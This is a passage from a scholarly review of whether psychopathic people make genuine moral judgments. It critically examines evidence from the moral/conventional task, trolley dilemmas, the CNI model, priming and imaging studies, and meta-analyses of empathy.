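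Quintelier and Fessler (2015), in *Confounds in moral/conventional studies*, respond to a separate complaint about the design by pointing out that the results held in a later experiment without the supposed flaws. They add that studies supporting the distinction have their own flaw, because someone who says that hitting would be wrong in any country may be assuming that every country has a rule against it.

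Stich and colleagues also explain that they deliberately described harmful acts that people might condemn for reasons unrelated to the harm. This is a legitimate way to refute the claim that harmful offences always produce moral answers, but it does less to undermine the task itself. Suppose a woman thinks that spanking is harmless discipline, and objects to the teacher's spanking only because it was illegal. She will say that spanking is OK where the law allows it, and the task will correctly classify her judgment as conventional. So a person can give conventional answers about a harmful act without any defect in moral understanding.

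Turiel's school can therefore give up the claim about all harmful acts and defend the task only for simple cases. Turiel and colleagues distinguish "prototypical" moral offences, where someone suffers harm or injustice and there are no important competing considerations, from disputed ones such as abortion. They also argue that some apparent moral disagreement comes from different beliefs about the facts. Orthodox Hindus in one study thought it seriously wrong for a son to eat chicken the day after his father's death, but they believed that this would deny salvation to the father's soul. Testing people on simple cases makes sense, because seeing no difference between an unprovoked punch and talking in class deserves more attention than being unsure about spanking.

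This is probably the best defence of the task, but it makes the criteria less important. In a 1991 study, many American students judged incest wrong in every country and whatever the law said, which are moral answers by Turiel's test. They mostly explained this by appealing to nature, religion or custom, not to harm. Turiel and colleagues chose not to call these judgments moral. If the researchers can overrule the test when its result looks wrong to them, it is not an independent way of identifying who makes moral judgments.

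Southwood (2011), in an article also called *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, proposes distinguishing moral from conventional judgments by the role that social practices play in grounding them. On this view, the most useful question in Blair's version of the task is "Why is it bad?", because the answer indicates whether the person is basing the judgment on a rule or on the victim. However, Blair's results have been least consistent on this question.

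### Sackris's case against moral judgment as a kind

Sackris thinks that no improvement to the task would help, because moral judgment is not a distinct kind of judgment. If people drew a deep distinction between moral and conventional offences, he argues, their brains should process the two differently. But neuroscientists who study moral judgment mostly report that it relies on general-purpose systems that also handle other decisions. Sackris knows of only one study that compared brain activity for the two kinds of offence (White and colleagues, 2017), and it found that both involve largely the same areas. He concludes that nobody can lose the capacity for moral judgment while keeping the capacity for other judgments, any more than someone could lose only the ability to decide what to have for dinner.

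This conclusion does not follow, because a general system can fail on one subject if it lacks the information it needs. A tone-deaf man may have excellent judgment about wine and furniture but be very bad at telling whether a choir is in tune. We can explain this without supposing damage to a special faculty for judging choirs. Blair's theory similarly requires only that psychopathic people get too little of one input, the unpleasant feeling that other people's distress produces.

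It is also doubtful that the moral–conventional distinction is real only if separate brain processes underlie it. Accountants distinguish gifts from loans, and the difference matters a great deal, but we would not expect to find it in a brain scan. Sackris anticipates that some readers will reject the demand for separate brain processes, and he falls back on the surveys showing that Turiel's criteria don't always occur together. Those surveys are a good reason to doubt that the criteria define morality, but they don't show that morality is no different from convention.

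If Sackris is right anyway, then psychopathic people clearly make moral judgments, since they judge what to do and what other people should do. But the claim also becomes less interesting, because an internalist or a sentimentalist could accept it and still ask whether psychopathic people make the particular judgments that other people make when moved by someone's suffering.

### The value of a pass or a fail

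If the task does not measure moral understanding, Blair's results do not show that psychopathic offenders lack it. Nichols's argument against rationalism then loses most of its evidence about psychopathic people, which came from the task. The same problem weakens Kumar's view that their moral judgment is only partial.

By the same reasoning, the later null results do not show that psychopathic people's moral understanding is intact. Critics of Blair sometimes forget this. Sackris cites the forced-choice study by Aharoni and colleagues as evidence that psychopathic people make moral judgments much as others do, but he argues in the same article that the moral–conventional distinction, which participants had to draw, has no deep significance. He can use the study to answer philosophers who trust the task, but not to support his own claim about psychopathic people's judgments.

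Externalists lose less than sentimentalists, because their case never depended on the task.

The groups still differ in their answers, even if it is unclear what the task measures. If boys with high psychopathy scores really do give a teacher's permission more weight when judging whether it is acceptable to hurt another child, they are giving that child's pain less weight than other boys do. That would be worth knowing even if philosophers never agreed on what makes a judgment moral.

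## Psychopathy in other tests of moral judgment

Psychologists have also tested psychopathic people's moral judgment in ways that do not depend on the distinction between morality and convention. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled results from sacrificial dilemmas like those Cima and Tassy used and from tests of moral reasoning based on Kohlberg's theory. They left out the moral–conventional task, so their findings neither support nor undermine Blair's.

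### A small average difference

In the best-known Kohlbergian dilemma, a man named Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. The test scores people on their reasons, so they can score well or badly whether or not they think he should steal it. Avoiding punishment and looking after oneself count as the least advanced reasons, and universal principles such as the value of human life count as the most advanced, a level most people never reach.

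Marshall and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.14 between psychopathy and unusual answers across 27 samples and 4,376 people (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22). People gave unusual answers when they accepted the sacrifice in a dilemma or gave less advanced reasons in a Kohlbergian test. The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas and 0.10 for Kohlbergian tests, and the second result could easily be chance.

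A correlation of 0.14 is small, with psychopathy accounting for about 2% of the differences in people's answers. Someone with a higher psychopathy score than 98% of the population would, on average, give more unusual answers than about 61% of people. If psychopathic people had no grasp of right and wrong, and these tests measured that grasp, the correlation should be far larger.

But correlations in the individual samples varied widely around this average, from −0.41 to 0.67, and Marshall and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the variation between samples is not due to chance. Fewer than one in ten participants came from forensic or psychiatric settings. Only two samples, totalling 80 men, combined the PCL-R with sacrificial dilemmas. The correlation was 0.02 in Cima's sample and 0.33 in the other. The average therefore mostly describes students and volunteers who filled in questionnaires.

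Published studies had an average correlation of 0.18 and unpublished ones 0.03, a difference just short of statistical significance. Journals may have preferred positive results, in which case even 0.14 is too high. But most of the unpublished samples took only Kohlbergian tests, which gave weaker results anyway, so the choice of test may explain part of the gap.

It is also doubtful that Kohlbergian scores measure moral knowledge. A swindler may argue about justice better than a kind person who can say nothing more principled than "it would hurt her". In one unpublished study of 29 violent offenders, men with higher scores on the affective facet of the PCL-R gave advanced reasons more often, while men with higher scores on the other facets gave them less often. The sample is very small, but the result for the affective facet is the opposite of what we would expect if shallow emotion made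 people worse at moral reasoning.

Marshall and colleagues separately analysed a third kind of test, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks how much various considerations matter to right and wrong. Among 4,294 people, those with higher psychopathy scores gave less weight to harm (correlation −0.26), fairness (−0.17), purity (−0.15) and authority (−0.14). The correlation for loyalty to one's group (−0.07) was not statistically significant. They did not count these differences as deficits. They compare the foundations to taste buds, since preferring sweet food to salty food does not make anyone's taste superior.

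The comparison works better for purity than for harm. Many people give purity little weight, and nobody infers that they misunderstand morality. But someone who thinks other people's suffering has little to do with right and wrong is missing something both sentimentalists and Kantians consider important. The result for harm therefore matters more to the philosophical dispute than the overall correlation of 0.14, although the harm result was not reliably stronger than the results for the other foundations.

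Questions about whether suffering matters resemble questions about callousness, so a callous volunteer may be describing one trait in both questionnaires. A 2011 study by Aharoni and colleagues found reduced concern for harm and fairness among 222 prisoners. The overlap between questionnaires is less of a worry in this study because trained raters scored the prisoners' psychopathy.

### Whether a utilitarian answer is a mistake

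Marshall and colleagues counted acceptance of the sacrifice as a sign of deficit, so anyone who would always kill one person to save five got the worst score. A utilitarian such as Jeremy Bentham might therefore have scored very badly. This scoring follows the usual practice in research on psychopathy, and Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that by some definitions these answers are the more rational ones.

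People can give the same answer for opposite reasons. One person pushes the man off the footbridge because she is horrified at the thought of five deaths, and another because he isn't bothered by the man's death. Research by the philosopher Guy Kahane and colleagues suggests that the second kind of reason is common. They found that people who accept these sacrifices tend to be permissive about harming others for a good end, but do not reliably show more impartial concern for everyone's welfare.

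Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues (2012) studied the second offender sample in *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy*. They divided psychopathic prisoners by anxiety because some researchers think the less anxious ones have a purer form of the condition, closer to the one Cleckley described. They tested 12 psychopathic men with low anxiety, 12 with high anxiety and 24 non-psychopathic prisoners. Both psychopathic groups accepted impersonal harms, such as flipping the switch, more often than the non-psychopathic prisoners did. Only the low-anxiety group was also more willing to harm someone personally to save more lives.

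The result for personal harm fits the idea that weak emotion makes it easier to push the man, since low anxiety is a sign of weak negative emotion. The result for impersonal harm fits less well, because most people accept those harms without much emotional resistance. Groups of 12 are also too small to settle a disagreement with Cima and colleagues, whose psychopathic group was not much larger.

A later Dutch study supports Cima's findings. The journalist Eric Dolan (2024) describes it in *Researchers observe a surprising moral tendency among impulsive psychopaths*. The forensic psychiatrist Ronald Rijnders and colleagues compared 24 psychopathic patients in secure hospitals with 28 guards and nurses from the same hospitals. The patients did not accept sacrifices more often than the staff did. Patients with more severe psychopathy accepted fewer sacrifices, especially when the harm was personal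 and avoidable. Rijnders suggests that very impulsive patients may reject such an act at once because it feels "too hot". This is surprising for people who supposedly feel little, but the evidence comes from a subgroup of an already small sample. The hospital staff also differed from the patients in much more than psychopathy.

Total psychopathy scores may hide effects that cancel out. Hauser, Neumann and colleagues (2021), in *Rational, emotional, or both?*, gave 60 offenders moral dilemmas and found that different components of psychopathy predicted opposite decisions. If callous men are more willing to sacrifice someone and impulsive men are less willing, a group with high scores for both may show no overall difference from other people.

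### Separating consequences, norms and inaction

Someone who accepts killing one person to save several might care more than others about consequences, care less about the rule against killing, or be more willing to act. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues designed the CNI model to separate these possibilities by measuring sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

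The model requires four versions of each dilemma. In one set, the participant directs a hospital in a developing country where a foreign student has caught a contagious virus. Two versions ask whether to give her a drug that would stop the virus from spreading but kill her. The other two ask whether to take her out of quarantine and send her home for treatment that would save her life but risk spreading the virus. A norm against killing forbids giving her the drug, and a norm of saving lives requires sending her home. In one version of each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people, and in the other it causes only stomach cramps, so the balance of harms and benefits changes while the norm stays the same.

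The model treats each answer as if the person followed the consequences with probability C. If they did not, they followed the norm with probability N. If they followed neither, they chose inaction with probability I. The chance that someone gives the student the fatal drug to stop a deadly virus is therefore C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). The other three versions have similar formulas, and researchers find the values of C, N and I that best match a person's answers. As *Beyond Trolleyology* stresses, these values describe patterns in the answers and do not reveal what went on in the person's mind.

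Consider two invented volunteers, Helen and Frank. Both have a C of 0.2 and an I of 0.5, so they are equally sensitive to consequences and equally ready to act. But Helen's N is 0.5 and Frank's is only 0.2. The model predicts that they will choose to act this often:

| Version of the dilemma | Helen | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids the act, benefits exceed costs | 40% | 52% |
| Norm forbids the act, costs exceed benefits | 20% | 32% |
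| Norm requires the act, benefits exceed costs | 80% | 68% |
| Norm requires the act, costs exceed benefits | 60% | 48% |

A psychologist who used only trolley problems, which are like the first row, would conclude that Frank was more utilitarian than Helen because he accepts more sacrifices. The other rows show that he also accepts more killings that do no good overall and carries out fewer rescues. Making the benefits exceed the harms raises both people's willingness to act by the same 20 points.

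People with more psychopathic traits seem to be less sensitive to moral norms. *Beyond Trolleyology* pooled the available studies and found that psychopathy had a correlation of −0.45 with sensitivity to norms, −0.15 with sensitivity to consequences and −0.16 with the preference for inaction. So people with more psychopathic traits are, if anything, slightly less utilitarian than others. The correlation with norms corresponds to about 21% of the variation between people, compared with 2% for the overall result of Marshall and colleagues. Psychopathy may have seemed to matter so little partly because trolley problems combine several tendencies in one answer.

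The result for norms also fits poorly with the view that psychopathic people judge as others do and merely fail to care, because it appears both when researchers ask whether an act is acceptable and when they ask what people would do. Tassy and colleagues found that psychopathy was linked to choice but not to judgment, and the CNI studies suggest why trolley problems are a poor way to compare the two. When people say what they would do rather than judge what is acceptable, they generally follow norms less, which should make them accept more sacrifices, but they are also more reluctant to act, which should make them accept fewer. These effects can cancel out in a trolley problem.

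Nearly all of this evidence comes from students and online workers who rated their own psychopathic traits, so it may not apply to psychopathic offenders. Careless participants could also produce some of the correlation. Someone who clicks at random will tend to show low sensitivity to both consequences (C) and norms (N) and, because most people firmly reject callous statements, to get an above-average psychopathy score. Carelessness should therefore link psychopathy to lower C as well as lower N, but several studies found the link with N and not with C, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

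In one of those studies, *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, Luke, Neumann and Gawronski tested 443 people and separated the four facets of psychopathy. They registered their plan in advance, which limited their scope to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Higher psychopathy was again associated with weaker sensitivity to norms, but not reliably with the other two tendencies. The affective and interpersonal facets accounted for the association, while the lifestyle and antisocial facets mattered less. The result for the affective facet fits the views of Blair and Prinz, but the interpersonal facet is less obviously about emotion.

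These findings conflict less than they seem to with a 2020 systematic review by Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths, who concluded that research with the PCL-R does not support the common belief that psychopathic people have no conscience. They reviewed studies of people whom clinicians had assessed, while Luke and colleagues studied the general public. A moderate correlation of −0.45 in the general public does not mean that anyone lacks a conscience, and many people with high psychopathy scores could still follow norms as closely as most others do. Still, the correlation is hard to reconcile with a claim that psychopathic traits make no difference to moral judgment. To settle the matter, researchers would need to give the CNI dilemmas to a large group of prisoners with PCL-R scores.

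The American study that asked some people for their own view and others for society's view also used the CNI model. People with more psychopathic traits misjudged how much society cares about consequences, and this seemed to explain why they were less sensitive to consequences themselves. Their greater readiness to act seemed to reflect personal standards, since they described society's view on acting much as others did. Both explanations seemed to apply to norms. So part of the best-supported difference may come from misjudging what other people condemn.

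### Accidents and threats

Most of these dilemmas involve deliberate harm, which a person can condemn just by noticing the bad intention. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012), in *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents*, looked for cases where noticing the intention would not be enough. In one story, Grace is touring a chemical plant and puts white powder from a container labelled "sugar" in her friend's coffee. The powder is poison and the friend dies. In another version, the label says "toxic" but the powder is sugar, so Grace tries to poison her friend and fails.

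Young and colleagues gave 48 such stories to 20 prisoners with PCL-R scores of 30 or more and 25 prisoners with scores of 20 or less. The men rated each act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (acceptable).

| Kind of act | Average rating, psychopathic men | Average rating, other men |
|---|---|---|
| Intended harm that succeeds | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Attempted harm that fails | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| Accidental harm | 4.63 | 3.84 |
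| Harmless act | 6.17 | 6.02 |

The two groups gave almost identical ratings except for accidents, which the psychopathic men found more acceptable. Young and colleagues suggest that most people find it hard to excuse Grace completely because the friend's death upsets them. If the death doesn't upset a psychopathic man, he judges her only by her innocent intention. This would also explain his ordinary ratings of deliberate harm, where the intention alone is enough to condemn the act.

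The difference for accidents was only borderline statistically significant. Across all 64 prisoners in the study, including 19 with intermediate scores, ratings of accidents had almost no correlation with the affective facet (0.08) and correlated most strongly with the interpersonal facet (0.24). If missing emotion explained the difference, we would expect the strongest correlation to be with the affective facet. Young and colleagues suggest that psychopathic men may instead concentrate on the intention and neglect information that conflicts with it, which resembles Maibom's account of narrow attention.

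Patients with ventromedial damage, who also have blunted emotions, showed a different pattern in the same task. They judged accidents as other people did but were unusually lenient about failed attempts to harm. A general blunting of emotion therefore can't explain both results, although the two conditions may affect different emotions.

The psychopathic men may not have been making a mistake either. If Grace had no way of knowing about the poison, many philosophers would say that she did nothing wrong, and that people who blame her are letting bad luck affect their judgment. In this case, weak feeling might lead to a better verdict. A sentimentalist can reply that a person who feels nothing about the friend's death has reached the right answer for the wrong reason, but if so, correct answers are a poor test of moral understanding.

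A defect is more likely to appear in judgments about threats, because psychopathic people respond weakly to fear, both their own and other people's. A sex offender asked about his victims' fear told an interviewer that he had been frightened himself, "and it wasn't unpleasant". Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, reasoned that such a man might condemn injuring people, since everybody has heard it is wrong, but see little wrong with frightening them.

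In their first study, 40 students and local volunteers judged whether it was acceptable to say things like "You better watch your back". Those with more psychopathic traits found frightening remarks more acceptable (a correlation of 0.35). Psychopathic traits did not correlate reliably with how much importance participants gave to harm on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (−0.13). But with only 40 people, chance could easily make one correlation this much stronger than the other.

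Cardinale and Marsh then wrote new stories in which fear and injury varied separately. A stranger in a park laughs at someone, who throws a rock at him. The rock either knocks the stranger out or just misses, and he either sees it coming or doesn't. They tested 39 people with these stories and then another 51. In both groups, the half with fewer psychopathic traits judged a near miss worse when it frightened the stranger than when he didn't notice it. The half with more psychopathic traits did not rate the two near misses significantly differently. Both halves condemned injuring him.

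Participants with more psychopathic traits still recognised that the stranger would be frightened. If the result holds up, they had enough cognitive empathy to understand the story but gave his fear less weight when judging what was acceptable. That would be a difference in moral judgment itself, which would fit Blair's emphasis on distress.

The evidence is fragile, though. When Cardinale and Marsh allowed for the general leniency of people with more psychopathic traits, they found no steady increase in tolerance for frightening others as those traits increased. The difference appeared only after they split each sample into a high half and a low half, and in the second sample it fell just short of significance. They argue that highly psychopathic people may reason differently from others, so a steady increase is the wrong thing to look for. But the high half of a group of Georgetown students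 and their neighbours will contain few such people, so a study of prisoners would be a much better test of the idea.

### Automatic reactions to words for wrongdoing

All of these tests rely on considered answers, which a manipulative person can adjust. Sinnott-Armstrong's claim that psychopathic people lack moral attitudes of their own rests on a faster test. *Implicit moral evaluations* (Cameron, Payne and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, describes how it works. Participants see two words flash up one after the other and have well under a second to say whether the second names something morally wrong, while ignoring the first. If "murder" appears before "baking", people sometimes call baking wrong. These mistakes indicate how strongly "murder" triggers an unintended reaction of "wrong".

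The answers also depend on how well the person can judge the second word as instructed and on a general tendency to answer "wrong" when unsure. Cameron and colleagues use a model to separate these influences from the automatic reaction. Without this separation, a person who was merely slow or careless might seem to have strong moral reactions.

Among 235 people, those with more psychopathic traits had weaker automatic reactions to words for wrongdoing (a correlation of −0.20). Reactions to unpleasant words with no moral meaning were not related to psychopathy, so the result does not seem to reflect weaker reactions to unpleasant things in general. People with more psychopathic traits also classified acts about as accurately as others did, which is some evidence that a person can judge acts correctly while reacting to them less strongly.

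The correlation is small, accounting for 4% of the variation in people's reactions, and these participants rated their own psychopathic traits. Sinnott-Armstrong reports a more dramatic effect in prison, where highly psychopathic prisoners had a "markedly reduced or absent" reaction to words for wrongdoing but responded normally to other negative words. His account gives no figures to show whether the reaction was reduced or absent. If it was only reduced, highly psychopathic prisoners have weak moral attitudes, and his conclusion that they make no moral judgments of their own goes too far.

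Young and colleagues cite an independent result that supports the same conclusion. In 2003 Nicola Gray and colleagues reported that psychopathic murderers had abnormally weak associations between violent words and unpleasant ones. But the task did not test judgments of right and wrong, so it may only show that these men find violence less unpleasant.

A weak reaction can have causes other than weak feeling. Cameron and colleagues think the automatic reaction depends partly on how readily moral rules come to mind, and they found stronger reactions in people who consider being moral an important part of who they are. A man who never thinks about morality might react slowly to "murder" for that reason alone. Priming tasks can also be unreliable when used to compare individuals. In a doctoral thesis, Pink (2025) developed two kinds of rapid test for how people see their own psychopathic traits.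 The tests that had people sort words into paired categories gave consistent results, but the priming tests did not. Pink was not measuring moral reactions, but the result is still a reason to want a published replication before courts rely on priming to decide whether a defendant can appreciate wrongness.

### The same verdict with a different brain response

Brain imaging might show whether psychopathic people reach ordinary moral judgments in an unusual way. In *Neural correlates of moral and non-moral emotion in female psychopathy* (2014), imprisoned women rated how serious a moral violation each picture showed. Their ratings were almost unrelated to their PCL-R scores, with every correlation below 0.09. But women with higher scores had a weaker response to the moral pictures at the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, a region involved in thinking about other people's minds.

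In *Neural responses to morally laden interactions in female inmates with psychopathy*, Yoder, Harenski and colleagues (2021) found a similar mismatch among 107 imprisoned women. The women watched one person harm or help another, then judged whether a facial expression matched what one of the two people felt. PCL-R scores were unrelated to accuracy, but women with higher scores had a stronger response to harm than to help in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region associated with deliberate control, and weaker coordination between the amygdala and other regions. The women were judging emotions, not right and wrong, so the study does not show directly how they made moral judgments.

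In an earlier study with the same kind of task, *Socioemotional processing of morally-laden behavior and their consequences on others*, male offenders with high psychopathy scores were better than others at identifying the feelings of the person who had been harmed or helped. Their brain responses differed in several regions, including the amygdala. Their accuracy supports the view that their cognitive empathy is good, at least when someone asks them to use it.

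The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex takes part in many tasks, so more activity there does not show that a person is reasoning in place of feeling, though several researchers have suggested something like this about psychopathic people. The direction of the difference also varies between studies. In *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy*, Yoder and colleagues (2015) scanned 88 male prisoners and found that high psychopathy went with less activity in that region when the men saw harm without having to evaluate it morally. The different task or the difference between men and women may explain the reversal, but a finding that changes direction so easily is weak support for a general theory.

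The Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)*, on a 2016 imaging study by Samantha Fede and colleagues, describes psychopathic people's moral processing as having a distinct neural signature. Even a reliable signature would not show whether their judgments were genuine. One child may remember that seven eights are 56 while another adds up eights, and a scanner would probably detect the difference, but both know the answer. Anyone who thinks emotion is part of moral judgment will say that morality differs from arithmetic in this way. To support that view with brain scans, they would need to show that the emotion is missing in psychopathic people, which a difference in brain activity does not establish by itself.

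## Whether psychopathic people lack moral emotions

Prinz and his opponents both need psychopathic people to lack moral emotions. Prinz uses this lack to explain why psychopathic people only seem to make moral judgments. For his opponents, someone who judges correctly is a counterexample to his theory only if that person lacks the relevant feelings. Both sides usually assume the emotions are missing because clinicians count a lack of guilt and empathy among the signs of psychopathy. But if psychopathic people feel much the same guilt and compassion as everyone else, their answers to questions about trolley dilemmas or school rules can't show whether moral knowledge needs emotion.

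### Counting 1,672 results

*Do Psychopathic Persons Lack Empathy?* (Larsen, McLaren and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough challenge to the premise. It reviews 66 studies, published between 1980 and 2023, that tested empathy in 5,711 people assessed with Hare's checklists. Some studies used questionnaires or tasks designed to measure empathy, and others asked people to name the emotions in faces or videos. Only 182 of the 1,672 results (10.89%) were statistically significant. Larsen and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that people with high scores differ in empathy, and that courts should not infer a lack of empathy from a score.

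This case is strong because in most of these studies clinicians had already rated the participants, partly on callousness and lack of empathy. If the ratings were accurate, the tests should have found these deficits. Larsen and colleagues add that clinicians find such traits hard to score reliably. An interviewer could easily mistake a long criminal record or an unpleasant manner for an absence of feeling.

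But a count of significant results does not measure how large an effect is. The average study in the review had about 87 participants. With that many people, about 5% of results would be significant if psychopathy were unrelated to empathy, and about 11% if the true correlation were 0.08. The count therefore fits a very small deficit, but not a large one across all the tests, because a correlation of 0.2 would give significant results nearly half the time, and 0.3 about four times in five.

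A larger deficit that affects only some of the tests could also produce this count. Suppose that one result in ten reflects a true correlation of 0.25 and the rest reflect no relation. Studies of 87 people would then produce significant results about 11% of the time, as before. This is realistic because the review combines tests of affective and cognitive empathy, and most descriptions of psychopathy suggest a deficit mainly in affective empathy.

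Larsen and colleagues found that 10.71% of the results from high-powered studies were significant, compared with 18.55% from low-powered ones. This is evidence against the idea that small studies are missing a real effect, because high-powered studies should then find it more often. They suspect that many of the positive findings are false, and that researchers got them by trying several analyses. This should lower our confidence in the positive findings. However, the overall rate is so close to the high-powered rate that the low-powered results must be a small fraction of the total, unless the comparison left many results out.

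The results are also not independent, because each study contributed about 25 on average. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy*, for example, reports 28 correlations from one group of inmates, between seven PCL-R scores and four scores from the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. In this test, people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person is feeling or thinking. Only one correlation was significant, and it linked a more impulsive lifestyle to better performance. We would expect about one significant result by chance, so this is good evidence against a large deficit on this test. But it is much weaker evidence than 27 null results from different groups of people would be.

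A null result can also come from a poor test. Measurement error shrinks correlations. If the true correlation were 0.3, and the reliability were 0.5 for the test and 0.7 for the psychopathy ratings, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.18. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tests have unknown or doubtful validity, and mention recent concerns about the eyes test.

They did not calculate an average effect because about half the data would have been missing or partly guesswork. More than a third of the studies gave incomplete statistics, and researchers had left more than a fifth of the results out of their papers. Researchers more often leave out null results than positive ones, so an average of the published figures would probably exaggerate the deficit. The meta-analyses that do find a deficit therefore call for some caution.

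### Concern for other people

Burghart and Mier (2022), in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, pooled 72 articles covering 15,016 people. They included only one empathy questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, to avoid mixing different things under the name "empathy". People with higher psychopathy scores reported less total empathy (a correlation of −0.31), less concern for others (−0.29), less perspective-taking (−0.22) and slightly less distress at other people's suffering (−0.14).

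These figures mostly describe the general public, who provided 66 of the 87 samples. The results for concern also depended heavily on how researchers measured psychopathy:

| Measure of psychopathy | Correlation with concern for others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Triarchic questionnaire, meanness | −0.62 | −0.70 to −0.54 |
| Psychopathic Personality Inventory, coldheartedness | −0.51 | −0.67 to −0.36 |
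| Levenson questionnaire, primary psychopathy | −0.49 | −0.55 to −0.43 |
| Levenson questionnaire, secondary psychopathy | −0.23 | −0.29 to −0.17 |
| Hare's checklists, Factor 1 | −0.02 | −0.29 to 0.26 |
| Hare's checklists, Factor 2 | 0.02 | −0.25 to 0.29 |

The scales with the strongest correlations rely on people's own ratings of how callous they are, and people who call themselves callous can be expected to report little concern for others. Burghart and Mier admit that this overlap may have inflated their results. They reply that psychopathy also correlates with perspective-taking, which psychopathy questionnaires seldom cover, and with traits such as boldness that have no obvious overlap with empathy. But a wish to look good could also produce some of these correlations, since someone who wants to seem nice will both deny being callous and claim to consider other people's points of view.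 Their better reply is that studies using tasks to measure affective empathy have found the same negative relation.

The results for Hare's checklists seem to give the sceptics only weak support, because they come from six studies and the confidence interval for Factor 1 runs from a moderate deficit in concern to a moderate surplus. Prisoners may also have more reason than students to claim concern they do not feel. Even so, in the brain-imaging study of about 800 imprisoned men, those with higher Factor 1 scores reported less concern. That sample probably deserves more weight than the six smaller ones.

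A much larger meta-analysis by Campos, Pasion and colleagues (2022), *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, separates psychopathy from antisocial behaviour. It combined 477 records covering 142,692 people. Groups with high psychopathy scores were 0.40 standard deviations lower than others in affective empathy and 0.22 lower in cognitive empathy. Antisocial groups showed the reverse pattern, scoring 0.11 lower in affective empathy and 0.43 lower in cognitive empathy. Callous and unemotional traits had the strongest relation to affective empathy, with correlations from −0.34 to −0.46. *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a meta-analysis of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, gives a similar correlation of −0.35 between psychopathy and affective empathy.

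A gap of 0.40 standard deviations is modest. If we picked one person at random from the high-psychopathy group and one from the comparison group, the first would have more affective empathy about 39% of the time. These averages give little reason to think that a typical person with a high psychopathy score has no affective empathy.

### Whether they cannot feel it or do not bother

Some psychopathic people may be able to feel for others but rarely do so. In a 2017 experiment by Nathan Arbuckle and Matthew Shane, which Burghart and Mier describe, 22 parolees looked at pictures of people in pain. When the researchers told them to increase their concern, the parolees, including those with high PCL-R scores, showed more activity in brain areas linked to affective empathy. Harma Meffert and colleagues had similarly concluded in 2013 that psychopathic people's responses to others are weak when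 spontaneous but fairly normal when deliberate.

Burghart and Mier suggest that psychopathic people attend so narrowly to their goals that they ignore a victim's feelings unless those feelings matter to the goal. Maibom's account also involves narrow attention, but on this view it causes the lack of feeling. This might also explain some of the null results in the 2025 review, because telling people to attend to somebody's emotion during a test removes the problem the test is meant to detect. The evidence is still thin, because only twenty-two parolees were tested and extra activity in a brain area does not prove that they felt anything for the people in the pictures.

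If the idea is right, Blair's theory could survive. Nobody tells a child in the playground to concentrate on how the other child feels, so a boy whose spontaneous response is weak would miss the lesson even if he were capable of a stronger one. The idea is a bigger problem for Prinz, who identifies moral belief with a disposition to disapprove. He would have to decide whether a feeling that comes only on request counts as that disposition. If it does, psychopathic people may have ordinary moral beliefs. If it doesn't, he needs to say how easily the feeling must come.

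### Reading other minds

*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies that used tasks, not self-descriptions, to measure how well 7,463 people could work out what others think and feel. People with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse (a correlation of −0.13), contrary to the usual picture, in which psychopathic people are also good at this. The result did not differ reliably between tasks about beliefs and tasks about emotions, or between psychopathy scores from clinicians and scores from questionnaires. In samples from prisons and psychiatric institutions, the correlation was −0.11, with a confidence interval that just included zero.

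Counting null results can mislead here. Song and colleagues calculated that a typical study had only about a 22% chance of detecting a correlation of this size, so we would expect mostly null results even though the pooled data show a small but fairly clear relation.

Psychopathy accounts for less than 2% of the differences in performance, so the deficit does little to weaken the argument that psychopathic people could learn right from wrong through cognitive empathy. But the deficit does count against the popular idea that psychopaths are unusually skilled at reading people. Swindlers may succeed because they are willing to exploit what anyone could see.

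Psychopathic people may have a more specific weakness in understanding how others feel. Burghart and Mier describe a 2004 study in which Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam found that psychopathic offenders recognised and understood social blunders as well as a comparison group did, but were worse at understanding how the people involved felt. People need this kind of understanding to see why a remark was cruel. However, Song and colleagues found no general difference between tasks about emotions and tasks about beliefs, so this result may not hold more widely.

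### Fear and other people's distress

Fear is not a moral emotion, but it matters to both Blair and Prinz, who think that people with weak negative emotions learn moral rules badly. In *Parsing Fear* (2016), Sylco Hoppenbrouwers, Berend Bulten and Inti Brazil noted that researchers had used "fear" for several things, including detecting a threat and responding to it physically, as when someone startles at a noise, and feeling afraid. Their meta-analysis found evidence that psychopathic people have a deficit in detecting and responding to threats, but much weaker evidence that they feel less afraid.

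This difference complicates arguments that start from laboratory measures. A man whose palms do not sweat at the sight of a snake may still truthfully say that it frightened him. If his feeling of fear is mostly intact, it is harder to argue that he could never have learned from punishment. For Blair's theory, though, the automatic response matters more, because the violence inhibition mechanism does not depend on the child's ability to describe a feeling.

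Blair's own results suggest a narrower deficit. In 1997 he and his colleagues measured psychopathic men's skin responses to different pictures. Sackris reports that the men reacted less than other offenders did to crying faces, but just as much to threatening pictures, such as a coiled snake or a shark's open mouth. This fits Blair's emphasis on distress and counts against the idea that all of a psychopathic person's emotions are weak. It fits less well with the general deficit in responding to threats that Hoppenbrouwers and colleagues found. A 2012 meta-analysis also doesn't support a narrow deficit. According to Song and colleagues, it found that people with psychopathic traits had trouble recognising emotions in general, not fear and sadness in particular.

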